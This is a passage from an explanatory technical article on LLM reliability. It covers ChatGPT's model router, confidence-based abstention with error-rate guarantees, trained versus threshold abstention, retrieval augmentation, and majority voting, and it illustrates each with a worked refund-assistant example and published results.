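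This guarantee, like others of its kind, assumes that future requests resemble the test requests. Guo and colleagues set their thresholds to keep a similar error measure at or below 5%, but it rose to 8.1% when the subject matter changed.

### What happened to automatic switching in ChatGPT?

Automatic escalation reached a mass audience in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT. The *GPT-5 system card* describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones and a router that chose between them. The router based its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and explicit requests to think hard. OpenAI trained it continuously on measured correctness, when users switched models and which responses they preferred. A preference for the slower model's response comes fairly close to measuring intervention value, although users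 can prefer a wrong answer.

OpenAI told users in *Introducing GPT-5* (2025) that they no longer needed to choose the right model for each task, but many soon wanted to. Fortune (2025) reported within a week that many critics blamed the router for GPT-5's disappointing debut. According to The Decoder, some users found the switching opaque and unreliable, and some suspected that OpenAI was using it to send costly requests to cheaper models. OpenAI added a menu with Auto, Fast and Thinking modes.

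By September 2025, OpenAI was also testing routing by type of risk. ChatGPT could switch models for a single message when a conversation touched on sensitive or emotional topics, according to Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT (quoted in Willison, 2025).

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically switching users on the free plan and the cheap Go plan to the reasoning model. After that, they got the fast GPT-5.2 Instant unless they selected Thinking themselves. The release note, reproduced in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, gives the reason as "To maximise choice". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting in its title.

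The published outcomes mostly concern usage. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) reports that the router had raised free users' use of reasoning models from less than 1% to 7% in four months. It also reports that the router reduced the number of daily users, who preferred speed to better answers. In the value rule, the cost $c$ includes the user's wait as well as the computation, so a router that ignores the wait will escalate too often. The system card doesn't report how often the router chose well, and usage figures don't measure how many answers the switching improved or worsened.

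Paying customers kept the router at first, but OpenAI gradually made it less prominent. In March 2026 it moved the automatic option for paid plans into a configuration menu, according to Devicebase's *Updates to the model picker in ChatGPT* (2026). By autumn, OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* described a slider that let paying users set the amount of thinking themselves. GPT-6 Sol covered every level except the highest, so for most of these users escalation now meant giving the same model more time. Free users got GPT-5.6 Luna and could select Think for harder questions.

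Automatic escalation remained in a few places. Business customers could still have ChatGPT add thinking automatically when the fastest level was selected. According to OpenAI (2026), from September 2026 ChatGPT's voice mode could call GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra to search or to reason through a harder question.

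## When does withholding an answer make a system more reliable?

A system with no better answer to offer can still withhold the one it has. That prevents an error if the answer was wrong and wastes a good answer if it was right, so the value of withholding depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, express this with a single number $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer earns $1-t$, a wrong one costs $t$, and abstaining earns 0. If an answer is right with probability $p$, returning it has an expected score of

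$$p(1-t)-(1-p)t=p-t,$$

so the system should answer only when $p>t$. This is Chow's rule in other units, with $t=1-c$. An operator who knows that a right answer is worth $g$ and a wrong one costs $w$ can set $t=w/(g+w)$. For example, $t$ is 0.75 if a wrong answer costs three times what a right one earns.

The table applies this score to the refund assistant's 1,000 requests, with and without its confidence threshold.

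| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score at $t=0.75$ | Score at $t=0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer all 1,000 | 800 | 200 | 50 | 500 |
| Answer 700 | 665 | 35 | 140 | 455 |
| Answer none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shop avoids 165 errors and loses 135 correct answers by withholding 300 replies. The net gain is $165t-135(1-t)=300t-135$, which is positive only if $t$ exceeds 0.45, the share of withheld replies that were correct (135 of 300). The shop can check its policy by grading a sample of withheld replies. If the share of correct answers in the sample is above $t$, the assistant is withholding too much.

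The rule works only if the score is a real probability, and ranking the answers well is not enough. Terven and colleagues had the model Qwen3-14B answer 2,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark, and released an answer only if its self-verification score exceeded $t$, which they set to 0.65 and then to 0.85. With the raw score, the system answered 71.0% of the questions on average over the two settings, and 35.7% of those answers were wrong. It averaged −0.075 points per question, so it would have done better to answer nothing. Calibrating the same score on 500 graded questions left the ranking of the answers unchanged, but reduced coverage to 20.2% and the error rate to 23.0%, and raised the average to +0.024 points. At $t=0.85$, however, the calibrated system answered only two of the 2,000 questions.

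Some errors also do more harm than others. If wrongly promising a refund loses a shop nine times what a right answer earns, the assistant should be 90% sure before it promises one, even if 75% is enough to refuse one. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies this idea to scientific claims, treating endorsement of a false claim as worse than rejection of a true one. Its system splits a claim into conditions and checks each against the evidence. It rejects the claim if the evidence contradicts any essential condition, but accepts it only if the evidence supports all of them. Across six models and two benchmarks, raw accuracy differed only modestly, while withholding low-confidence conclusions reduced errors substantially at moderate coverage. However, the paper's scoring neither penalizes abstention nor rewards right answers, so it needs a coverage requirement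 to rule out a system that never answers, which would be perfect by that measure alone.

### How can an operator guarantee an error rate?

Many operators don't know how much harm an error causes, but know what error rate they could tolerate, say 5% of the answers that users see. A threshold that gave 5% on past requests may give a higher rate on new ones, because the past requests may have been unusually easy by chance. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, allow for this by requiring a pessimistic estimate of the error rate to stay below the limit. Let $\alpha$ be the limit on selective risk and $\delta$ the accepted probability that the procedure picks a threshold whose selective risk exceeds $\alpha$.

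1. The operator runs the finished system on a set of calibration requests with known answers. For each one, the operator records an uncertainty score and whether the answer was wrong.
2. The operator fixes $K$ candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each candidate, the operator counts the $n$ answers with a score at or below the threshold and the $m$ wrong ones among them.
4. From these counts, the operator computes an upper bound on the true error rate. The simplest one, Hoeffding's, is

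$$B=\frac{m}{n}+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

5. The system uses the most permissive threshold for which $B\le\alpha$. If there is none, the operator can't promise this limit with this model, score and amount of data.

Each bound is too low with probability at most $\delta/K$, so the probability that any of the $K$ bounds is too low is at most $\delta$. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one that keeps selective risk within the limit.

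Suppose the shop's 1,000 requests were calibration data, with $\delta=0.05$ and 20 candidate thresholds. For the threshold that let through 700 answers with 35 errors, Hoeffding's bound on the error rate is 11.5%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is about 7.8%. The shop can therefore promise an error rate of at most 8%, but not the 5% it observed. Even with no errors, a threshold would have to let through at least 117 graded answers for the exact bound to fall to 5%.

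Dong and Shinnou tested the method on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy over ten answers as the score. The table shows results with the exact bound for four of the models on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Each figure is an average over random splits of the data into a calibration half and a test half.

| Model | Errors when answering everything | Coverage at a 5% limit | Errors at a 5% limit | Coverage at a 10% limit | Errors at a 10% limit |
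|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 16.8% | 66.1% | 4.4% | 86.5% | 9.2% |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 18.2% | 65.5% | 4.3% | 83.9% | 9.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 27.1% | 39.1% | 4.1% | 60.8% | 9.0% |
| Vicuna-13B | 34.7% | 4.1% | 5.5% | 13.2% | 7.1% |

A model that rarely errs can meet a strict error limit by withholding few answers, but one that errs often may have to withhold so many that it is of little use. Vicuna-13B's average error rate of 5.5% is above the limit, and it covers only the 14 of 100 splits in which the procedure found a threshold. The other 86 count as successes under the guarantee. A weak model tends to get a threshold only when the half of the data used for calibration happens to be easy, so an operator who barely obtains one should trust it less than $\delta$ suggests.

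The proof also doesn't quite cover the experiments. Dong and Shinnou used $\delta$ for every threshold instead of $\delta/K$ and tried every score that occurred in the calibration data. They justify this by fixed-sequence testing, which tries thresholds in a set order and needs no correction because it stops at the first failure. Their algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. The measured error rates were still mostly below the limits, but an operator who wants the guarantee should use the version in the proof.

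Like the guarantee for cascades, this one holds only if future requests resemble the graded ones. The model and its settings must also stay the same, and the grades must be right. For TriviaQA, Dong and Shinnou counted an answer as right if its similarity to the reference answer reached 0.6 on an automatic measure, so the limit applies to errors as defined by that measure, not directly to factual errors. Random grading mistakes mostly make a system too cautious. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration grades for one model, its coverage fell from 84.9% to 8.5%. A grader that tends to accept wrong answers would be more dangerous, because it would lead the procedure to choose too permissive a threshold.

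### Why can the guarantee fail for some requests?

A system can meet a limit on its average error rate and still make far more errors on some kinds of request. The shop's average of 5%, for example, combined error rates of 2.5% for deliveries and 20% for refunds. If the shop had set $t$ to 0.9, its assistant should have withheld the refund answers. If refund answers grew to half of all answers after Christmas and each topic kept the same error rate, the average would rise to just over 11% without any change to the model or the threshold.

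Salem and colleagues deliberately produced this kind of shift using school science questions and three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. They set the limit at 10% and $\delta$ at 5%. They calibrated on equal shares of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested on a mix in which half the questions were hard. The table shows how often the overall error rate exceeded the limit in 500 trials.

| Model | One threshold, same mix | One threshold, harder mix | One threshold per difficulty level, harder mix |
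|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 11% | 47% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9% | 32% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 9% | 15% | 11% |

Even without a shift, the single threshold violated the limit in more than the intended 5% of trials. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Another likely cause is that they chose the best of 100 thresholds without dividing $\delta$ by 100, and chance variation in the test halves would add some violations.

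They had defined difficulty by the model's own uncertainty score, which could have made the shift unusually damaging to a threshold on that score. But when they used another model's score instead, a single threshold still broke the limit in 31–39% of trials, so the definition alone does not explain the problem.

Separate thresholds protect each group, but each threshold needs enough graded examples, and a guarantee that covers all the groups at once needs a smaller $\delta$ for each. Salem and colleagues' method provides this guarantee by dividing $\delta$ among the groups, and it uses a broader group's threshold where a narrow one doesn't allow an answer. In the test without a shift, it cut coverage from 84.9% to 47.8% for Qwen3-4B and from 69.5% to 47.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models' error rates fell to about 2%, far below the 10% limit, so the method withheld many answers that the operator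 would have been willing to release.

Changing the prompt can hurt reliability as much as a change in the requests. With Qwen3-4B, a threshold calibrated on the standard prompt gave an error rate of 7.3%. Switching to a prompt that asked for reasoning, while keeping the same threshold, raised the error rate to 20.3%. Recalibrating brought it down to 6.7%, but coverage fell from 67.4% to 36.0%. Wording the prompt more formally hardly changed the error rate. Operators can't easily tell in advance whether a new prompt will raise the error rate, so it is safest to recalibrate after every prompt change.

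### Is it better to train the model to abstain?

A developer can train a model to reply "I don't know" instead of filtering its answers. The two approaches are hard to compare because they usually answer different shares of the questions. A model that answers 5% of questions will probably have a lower error rate than one that answers 80%, even if it is worse at predicting which questions it would get wrong.

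Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*. They trained each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to abstain, counted the questions it then answered, and set a confidence threshold for the original model so that it answered the same number. They used three sets of factual questions (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA) and gave the models no documents.

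The comparison covers three training methods. R-Tuning fine-tunes the model on examples that express uncertainty when a question is beyond the model's knowledge. TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. UCPO also uses reinforcement learning, but adjusts the rewards during training to stop the model from settling into a narrow range of answer rates. The table shows the error rate among answered questions, averaged over the nine combinations of model and question set. Coverage is equal within each row but not between rows.

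| Training method | Model trained to abstain | Original model with semantic entropy threshold | Original model with probe threshold | Accuracy-trained model with probe threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 24.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL | 26.9% | 31.3% | 31.5% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 26.1% | 22.6% |

An ordinary model with a threshold beat two of the three trained alternatives. TruthRL did better than the threshold, but this could be because it had learned when to abstain or because its answers had improved. To separate the two, Zhang and colleagues write selective risk as

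$$R=\frac{r_0}{\phi}-G_{\text{ans}}-\frac{1-\phi}{\phi}\,G_{\text{dis}},$$

where $r_0$ is the original model's error rate without abstention and $\phi$ is coverage. $G_{\text{ans}}$ is the number of wrong answers that training turned right, minus the number of right answers it turned wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. $G_{\text{dis}}$ is the share of withheld questions that the original model would have got wrong.

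For the refund assistant, $r_0$ is 0.2, $\phi$ is 0.7 and $G_{\text{dis}}$ is 165/300, or 0.55. If the answers don't change, selective risk is $R=0.286-0.236=0.05$, or 5%. If training corrected a net 14 of the 700 answers, $G_{\text{ans}}$ would be 0.02 and selective risk would fall to 3%, but the assistant would be no better at choosing what to withhold.

This is roughly what happened with TruthRL. On average, 84.3% of the questions it declined were ones the original model would have got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy and only 59.5% for one on average log-probability. TruthRL's advantage over semantic entropy came from $G_{\text{ans}}$, which averaged 5.1 percentage points. So the training taught the model to abstain about as well as a good confidence score could, and also to answer better.

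A developer could get the second benefit by training for accuracy alone and adding a threshold afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tried this with a probe as the confidence score. Across three settings of TruthRL's reward for abstaining, this approach had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons. The average advantage was 1.5 points, but it came entirely from a 5.1-point advantage on Qwen3-8B. TruthRL was slightly ahead on the other two models. Accuracy training also weakened some of the models' own confidence signals, especially for Llama-3.1-8B, so a developer should refit the score after training.

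The better reason to prefer a threshold is that an operator can adjust it in a moment. Changing TruthRL's reward for abstaining required retraining the model, and even then coverage varied by less than five points in eight of the nine combinations.

Terven and colleagues found a possible reason such rewards have so little effect. Their reinforcement learning algorithm sampled eight responses to each question and reinforced those that scored above the group's average. If every response in a group attempts an answer, changing $t$ shifts all the scores by the same amount, which cancels when the algorithm subtracts the average. The penalty for errors then has no direct effect on abstention until the model happens to abstain in some of the samples.

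They tested four versions of this training on Qwen3-14B and found no consistent difference between them. The best averaged +0.009 on TriviaQA, compared with +0.024 for the calibrated filter on the untrained model. A separate selector, trained on 8,000 graded answers to judge whether an answer was right, scored highest at +0.042, with 30.9% coverage and a 14.5% error rate. This comparison is weaker evidence than Zhang and colleagues' experiment because it doesn't hold coverage equal and the selector was trained on about four times as many questions as the reinforcement learning used.

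The selector's success also didn't carry over to new questions. On 500 questions from NQ-Open, every system scored below zero, including the selector at −0.012, so an operator with these values of $t$ would have done better by withholding every answer. The scores were low partly because grading required an exact match with a reference answer. In a reviewed sample of 150 responses across both datasets, 40 that the program had marked wrong were right. Correcting the sampled grades raised the selector's score on NQ-Open to −0.004, which is too close to zero to tell whether answering was worthwhile.

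### Why do reasoning models answer unanswerable questions?

All of these questions had an answer, even if the model didn't know it. A mathematics problem with a missing number has no answer, and the right response is to point out what is missing. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave such problems to five open reasoning models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They prompted the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but most of the models failed to do so on more than half of the problems.

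The model failed in two ways. Sometimes it invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem, and calculated an answer from it. In other cases it kept reconsidering the problem until it ran out of tokens.

Liu and colleagues interrupted the failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the attempts that would have run out of tokens, the model replied "I don't know" at least once, and it could often explain correctly why the problem had no answer. For most of the models, a probe on their activations could also distinguish answerable from unanswerable problems with over 80% accuracy by the end of their reasoning. So the models often had the information they needed to abstain.

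They attribute the failures to the models recognising the flaw too weakly to stop reasoning. When interrupted during failed attempts, the models answered "I don't know" less often, and with lower confidence, than during successful ones. This doesn't explain why the models tend to carry on, though Ren and colleagues' suggestion that training teaches them to expect a solution would fit.

The proposed repair runs the probe after each segment of reasoning. If the probe indicates that the problem is probably unanswerable, the system inserts an instruction not to make assumptions and to stop if anything is missing. The next table shows the results on 284 unanswerable and 284 answerable problems.

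| Model | Abstained on unanswerable problems, before | After repair | Answerable problems solved, before | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

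This is a large improvement, though the models still failed on 22–39% of the unanswerable problems. The repair is worth the lost solutions only if such problems are common enough. If a correct abstention counts as much as a correct solution, the repair has a net benefit for Qwen3-14B once about 6% of problems are unanswerable. That estimate is rough because the loss on answerable problems was only about four out of 284.

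The gain in reliability is also smaller than the abstention rates suggest. For Qwen3-8B, most of the increase in abstention came from attempts that would otherwise have run out of tokens, which a system can easily detect. Invented answers, which give no sign of failure, fell only from 16.6% to 12.4% of unanswerable problems. Stopping the reasoning early without the added instruction raised that share to 30.3%.

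### How many right answers do extra checks lose?

Operators often add checks one after another, hoping each will make the output more accurate. InfoQ's *LLM Reliability Layers Under Test* describes a benchmark of six such checks, in which voting and self-correction did not recover accuracy and only withheld doubtful records. Fixed rules did better than checks by paid models, and the quality of the first extraction limited how many usable records the pipeline could produce. The article therefore recommends replacing generation with lookups where possible and tracking yield as well as accuracy. Withholding replies lowered the refund assistant's yield, the share of requests answered correctly, from 80% to 66.5%.

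A check can still be useful if it reveals an error the user would otherwise miss. For example, a program that turns business questions into database queries can return a plausible number from the wrong query. In *Developing and Benchmarking Verification Algorithms to Improve Text-to-SQL Generation*, Alrashed, Sukoon and colleagues (2026) built checks for such errors, including one that translates the query back into plain language and compares it with the question. The checks flagged 64% of a leading system's errors, and a deployed system could decline to answer in those cases. The researchers also found that over two-thirds of the apparent failures on the benchmarks came from faulty reference answers, so a threshold calibrated on those benchmarks would have been too strict.

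*Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (Lee, 2026) tested QueryProof, a whole agent for such questions. A 7-billion-parameter model proposes what a business term means and writes the query, but fixed rules determine whether the agent answers, asks, declines or refuses. If the shop had defined two kinds of revenue, for example, the rules would make the agent ask which one a manager meant. The rules are then used to check the result, for instance that the query covered the right period.

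On 80 test tasks, QueryProof responded correctly to 53.7%, compared with 30.0% for a 32-billion-parameter model without these rules. Of the 37 answers it returned, all 24 to answerable questions were right, and the other 13 were to questions on which it should have asked or abstained. It also declined many questions that it could have answered. A further step that escalated or abstained according to confidence had helped on the validation tasks, but it withheld too many answers on the test tasks, where QueryProof did slightly better without it (56.2%).

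The size of the improvement is uncertain. When Lee accounted for many tasks coming from the same templates, the confidence interval for the difference included zero. Lee also found that some of QueryProof's rules contained phrases from the test questions, and removed them before the test, but other design choices may also have benefited from knowledge of the questions.

The checks rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but they let many errors through. During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on the validation tasks. To catch the remaining errors, Lee fitted a confidence model to answers that had passed. It was worse than the hand-weighted score it replaced, both at estimating the chance of an error and at choosing which answers to withhold.

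One plausible reason is that the checks had already removed the easily recognised errors, so the remaining ones looked much like right answers and there were few examples to learn the difference from. A shop that adds a rule check to the refund assistant should therefore retest its confidence score on replies that have passed the check, because a score that worked on all replies may barely separate right from wrong among these.

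## When do retrieving documents or sampling again repair an answer?

Withholding a wrong reply prevents an error but leaves the customer without an answer. Retrieving documents or sampling again may correct the reply, though either can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. Retrieval gives the model information it didn't have, while sampling again gives it another attempt with the same information.

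The harm rate limits how much accuracy a router can add over always intervening. Suppose a model answers a share $p$ of requests correctly, and an intervention changes a share $r$ from wrong to right and a share $h$ from right to wrong. Always intervening then gives an accuracy of $p+r-h$. An oracle that skips the intervention only where it does harm reaches $p+r$, so its advantage is $h$. If looking up documents spoils two answers in 100, a router that decides when to look them up can beat always doing so by at most two percentage points, though it may still save money by skipping some lookups.

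### What has to go right for retrieval to help?

Retrieval repairs an answer if the model lacks a fact, some document contains it, the search finds that document and the model uses it. Every step must succeed, so the share of errors repaired is the product of the shares at each step. Suppose 60% of the refund assistant's 200 errors come from missing facts, the shop's documents contain 80% of those facts, the search finds 75% of the relevant documents, and the model uses 90% of what it receives. Retrieval then repairs $0.6\times0.8\times0.75\times0.9\approx32\%$ of the errors, or about 65. A perfect search would raise that only to about 86. It couldn't find the Christmas notice, for example, because nobody added it to the documents.

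Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, tested the later steps separately. Their agents searched a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents for answers to hard questions they had previously got wrong. Showing the agents 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of documents containing the answer that they found by 8.6 percentage points, but accuracy rose by only about 0.5 points, with a confidence interval from −5 to 6.

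The agents saw only titles and short previews, and had to open a page to read it. Even with the right page at the top of the first results, they opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs. Compared with unaided search, placing the page there raised accuracy by 22 points for Qwen3.5 and 10 for Nemotron. Putting the decisive passage directly into the prompt raised it by 57 points for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.

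In 19 of 51 runs, Nemotron kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer, even though the passage was in its prompt. Of its 26 readable answers, 21 were correct. These figures are rough because the tests used only 25 or 26 questions, but they suggest that an operator should check whether the model ever opened the right page before paying for a better search engine.

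### How can retrieved text spoil a right answer?

A search engine usually returns its closest matches even if none of them answers the question. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, give the example of someone asking when Abraham Lincoln was born and a passage that gives the birth date of his eldest son. They told models to answer from a passage or reply that it contained no answer, and defined the distracting effect of an irrelevant passage $d$ on a question $q$ as

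$$DE_q(d)=1-P(\text{no response}\mid q,d).$$

Irrelevant passages near the top of the results were more distracting than those further down. Adding a reranker, a second model that reorders the results, made the top-ranked irrelevant passages even more distracting. An irrelevant passage that a good search engine ranks highly probably resembles a real answer. The more distracting passages also reduced accuracy more when the prompt included the correct passage. Better search therefore finds the right document more often, but the irrelevant passages it still returns are more likely to cause wrong answers.

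Retrieval can also stop a model from giving an answer it gets right without documents. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B on 37 questions about well-known facts. The model answered correctly in 83.7% of runs without documents and 77.6% with retrieved ones. Given three true but off-topic passages, it declined to answer in all 147 runs. When asked which team Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without documents but replied "Not enough information" with them.

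The cause was an instruction to answer only from the supplied text. The runs without documents had to use a different instruction, so the six-point gap doesn't isolate the harm from retrieval. The strict instruction is probably right for the refund assistant, since the model can't infer this shop's policy from what it remembers about return policies in general. For general-knowledge questions, the instruction prevents the model from giving good answers from memory when the search fails to find the relevant text.

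### Is it better to retrieve only when the model is unsure?

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (Sah, Zhang and Lian, 2026) compared retrieval policies on 3,000 questions from six benchmarks, using one model each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the routed policy, the model gave a provisional answer and a confidence score. If the score was below a threshold chosen on separate questions, the system retrieved up to five passages and the model answered again. The scores in the table are F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of a reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 1.

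| Policy | Mean F1 | Passages per question | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0.401 | 0 | 529 |
| Always retrieve | 0.467 | 4.97 | 1,202 |
| Retrieve for the same number of questions, chosen at random | 0.459 | 3.93 | 1,037 |
| Retrieve when confidence is low | 0.483 | 3.95 | 1,540 |
| Oracle | 0.523 | 3.97 | 1,055 |

Routing had the highest F1 of the real policies and used 20% fewer passages than always retrieving, but the extra call for a confidence score raised token use by 28%. Routing was ahead of always retrieving in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. Only three of the 18 differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests, two favouring routing and one favouring always retrieving.

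It is also doubtful that the lead came from choosing the right questions for retrieval. Under the routed policy, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 retrieved for 98.5% of questions, almost the same as always retrieving, yet its F1 rose by an average of 0.016, as much as the overall lead. On Natural Questions, one of the two significant wins, GPT-5.5 skipped retrieval for 1.2% of questions. Skipping those could have raised the mean by at most 0.012, but the measured gain was 0.034. Most of that gain must have come from something else, perhaps a difference between the prompts or chance variation between runs.

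Another analysis avoids this problem by using confidence to choose between answers the two fixed policies had already produced. For Gemini 3.5 Flash, this gave an F1 of 0.500 with retrieval for 62.6% of questions. Always retrieving also averaged 0.500, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions. Using confidence therefore seems to have reduced the number of searches without losing accuracy, but it didn't improve the answers.

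Low confidence only weakly predicted whether retrieval would improve an answer (AUROC 0.628). This is unsurprising, because confidence does not indicate whether the documents contain the missing fact or whether the search will find it.

Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tried to predict the gain from retrieval directly. Statistics about the words in the question had a correlation of about 0 to 0.1 with the actual gain. The correlation was up to 0.50 for a classifier trained on the question and the retrieved passages, and up to 0.89 for one that could also read the answers with and without retrieval. A predictor based on the model's internal state before it wrote either answer fell between the two.

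They then used this internal predictor to decide whether to give the model the passages. The table shows GPT-4o's ratings of answer quality for Falcon3-10B with keyword search.

| Questions | Never retrieve | Always retrieve | Predictor | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open | 0.380 | 0.477 | 0.501 | 0.558 |
| HotpotQA | 0.317 | 0.525 | 0.530 | 0.587 |
| TriviaQA | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.782 | 0.821 |

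The predictor captured about 30% of the possible improvement over always retrieving on two of the benchmarks and 8% on HotpotQA. The advantage was generally smaller with a stronger search method. This kind of routing protects against bad passages, but the system still has to run the search every time because the predictor needs the passages.

In some settings, there is almost nothing to gain from choosing when to retrieve. In *Intrinsic Sequence-Likelihood Confidence in Retrieval-Dominated Extractive QA*, Lee, Sung and colleagues (2026) tested a router that chose whether Llama-3.1-8B would answer from memory, retrieve or abstain. The router used the model's average token probability and the similarity between the retrieved text and the answer based on it. Another model wrote the questions from a collection of documents, and the researchers fixed their criteria for success before running the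 tests. On technical documents, the router's choice between memory and retrieval was right for 68.4% of questions, compared with 80.6% for always retrieving. On encyclopedia articles, the figures were 74.6% and 81.4%.

Four models each answered only 5 to 14 of 2,860 questions correctly from memory but wrongly with retrieval. Retrieval therefore harmed at most 0.5% of answers, and even an oracle choosing between memory and retrieval could have gained no more than that over always retrieving. When the search didn't rank the right passage first, Llama answered correctly from memory only 4–8% of the time. Abstaining removed some errors, but the router still got only 72.5% right among the 81% of technical questions it answered, so the shop would do better to retrieve for every question and answer them all.

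They also used confidence to help select questions for further training. None of the four models met both criteria, which were to outperform the same model without that training and the same model trained on randomly chosen questions. These results provide little evidence about settings where models already know many of the answers, because retrieval has a large advantage when every question comes from a document. Questions about the shop's return policy do come from a document, and the assistant can't have learned the current policy in training, so it should look it up every time.

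### When does a majority vote help?

The most common form of resampling is to generate several answers and return the most frequent, which researchers call self-consistency. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each sample is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are, so

$$P_5=\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}p^k(1-p)^{5-k}.$$

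With $p=0.6$, this is $0.346+0.259+0.078\approx0.68$. With $p=0.4$, it is about 0.32. Voting makes the model's more likely answer even more likely, whether or not it is right. With more than two possible answers, the right one only has to be more common than each wrong one to win the vote.

A few extra votes can therefore raise average accuracy even when many more would lower it. Suppose every question has two possible answers, and a model has a 90% chance of being right on each question in the easier half and a 45% chance on each in the harder half. A single sample is right 67.5% of the time on average. A majority vote over five samples raises accuracy to 99% on the easy questions and lowers it to 41% on the hard ones, for an average of 70%. With 101 votes, accuracy barely rises further on the easy questions but falls to about 16% on the hard ones, and the average drops to 58%. *A Survey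 on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes experiments in which accuracy rose and then fell as the number of calls grew.

*When Self-Consistency Hurts* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested two very small models on mathematics problems, comparing a vote among five answers with a single answer built from the most probable tokens. Across eight combinations of model version and benchmark, voting rescued 4–12.5% of the answers (wrong to right) and harmed 3–10.5% (right to wrong). It improved accuracy in seven combinations. In the eighth, it rescued 4% and harmed 7%, lowering accuracy from 12.5% to 9.5%. In 80–90% of the harms, the winning answer had at most two of the five votes, so a system could reasonably keep the single answer unless another one wins clearly.

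They also built a gate that used the first answer's token probabilities, and in some versions features of the question, to decide whether to vote. It cut computation by 36–79% and kept about 98% of voting's accuracy. The two versions of Qwen would have kept 95% and 97% without ever voting, so the gate preserved little extra accuracy for them. It was more useful for the two versions of Gemma, which would have kept only 83% and 85%.

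Voting can also determine which questions go to another model. Jourlin (2026) tested this in *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* on 500 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine several facts. Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, answered each question five times. If at least four answers agreed, the system accepted them. Otherwise, it sent the question to GPT-OSS-20B.

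| Policy | Exact match |
|---|---|
| Phi-4, one answer | 0.462 |
| Phi-4, vote of three | 0.482 |
| Phi-4, vote of five | 0.496 |
| Send a random 45% of questions to GPT-OSS | 0.524 |
| Send the 45% with low agreement to GPT-OSS | 0.552 |
| Oracle choice between the two models | 0.588 |

The gain from three votes could be due to chance, since the confidence interval for the vote runs from 0.440 to 0.522. The cascade's gain is clearer, and its score stayed between 0.546 and 0.552 in three runs. Its 2.8-point lead over random routing shows that the second model was especially useful on questions with low agreement.

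However, the comparison doesn't include sending every question to GPT-OSS. If sending a random 45% of questions there raised the score from 0.496 to 0.524, sending all of them should raise it to about 0.56. The cascade therefore probably did no better than always using GPT-OSS, though it called GPT-OSS for fewer than half the questions.

### Why do samples agree on a wrong answer?

The calculation for five votes assumed independent samples, but samples from one model share its training, its prompt and any documents it lacks. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the loss as an effective number of votes,

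$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. With $\rho=0.3$, eight samples are worth 2.6 independent ones, and no number of samples is worth more than $1/0.3\approx3.3$. Asking each sample to use a different reasoning strategy seems a natural remedy, but it didn't work in the paper's experiments on competition mathematics.

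Shared causes can also put a floor under the error rate. Let $S$ stand for everything the samples have in common on a request, and $p(S)$ for the chance that one sample is right given $S$. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as the number of votes grows, the probability of a wrong majority approaches

$$P\left(p(S)<\tfrac12\right).$$

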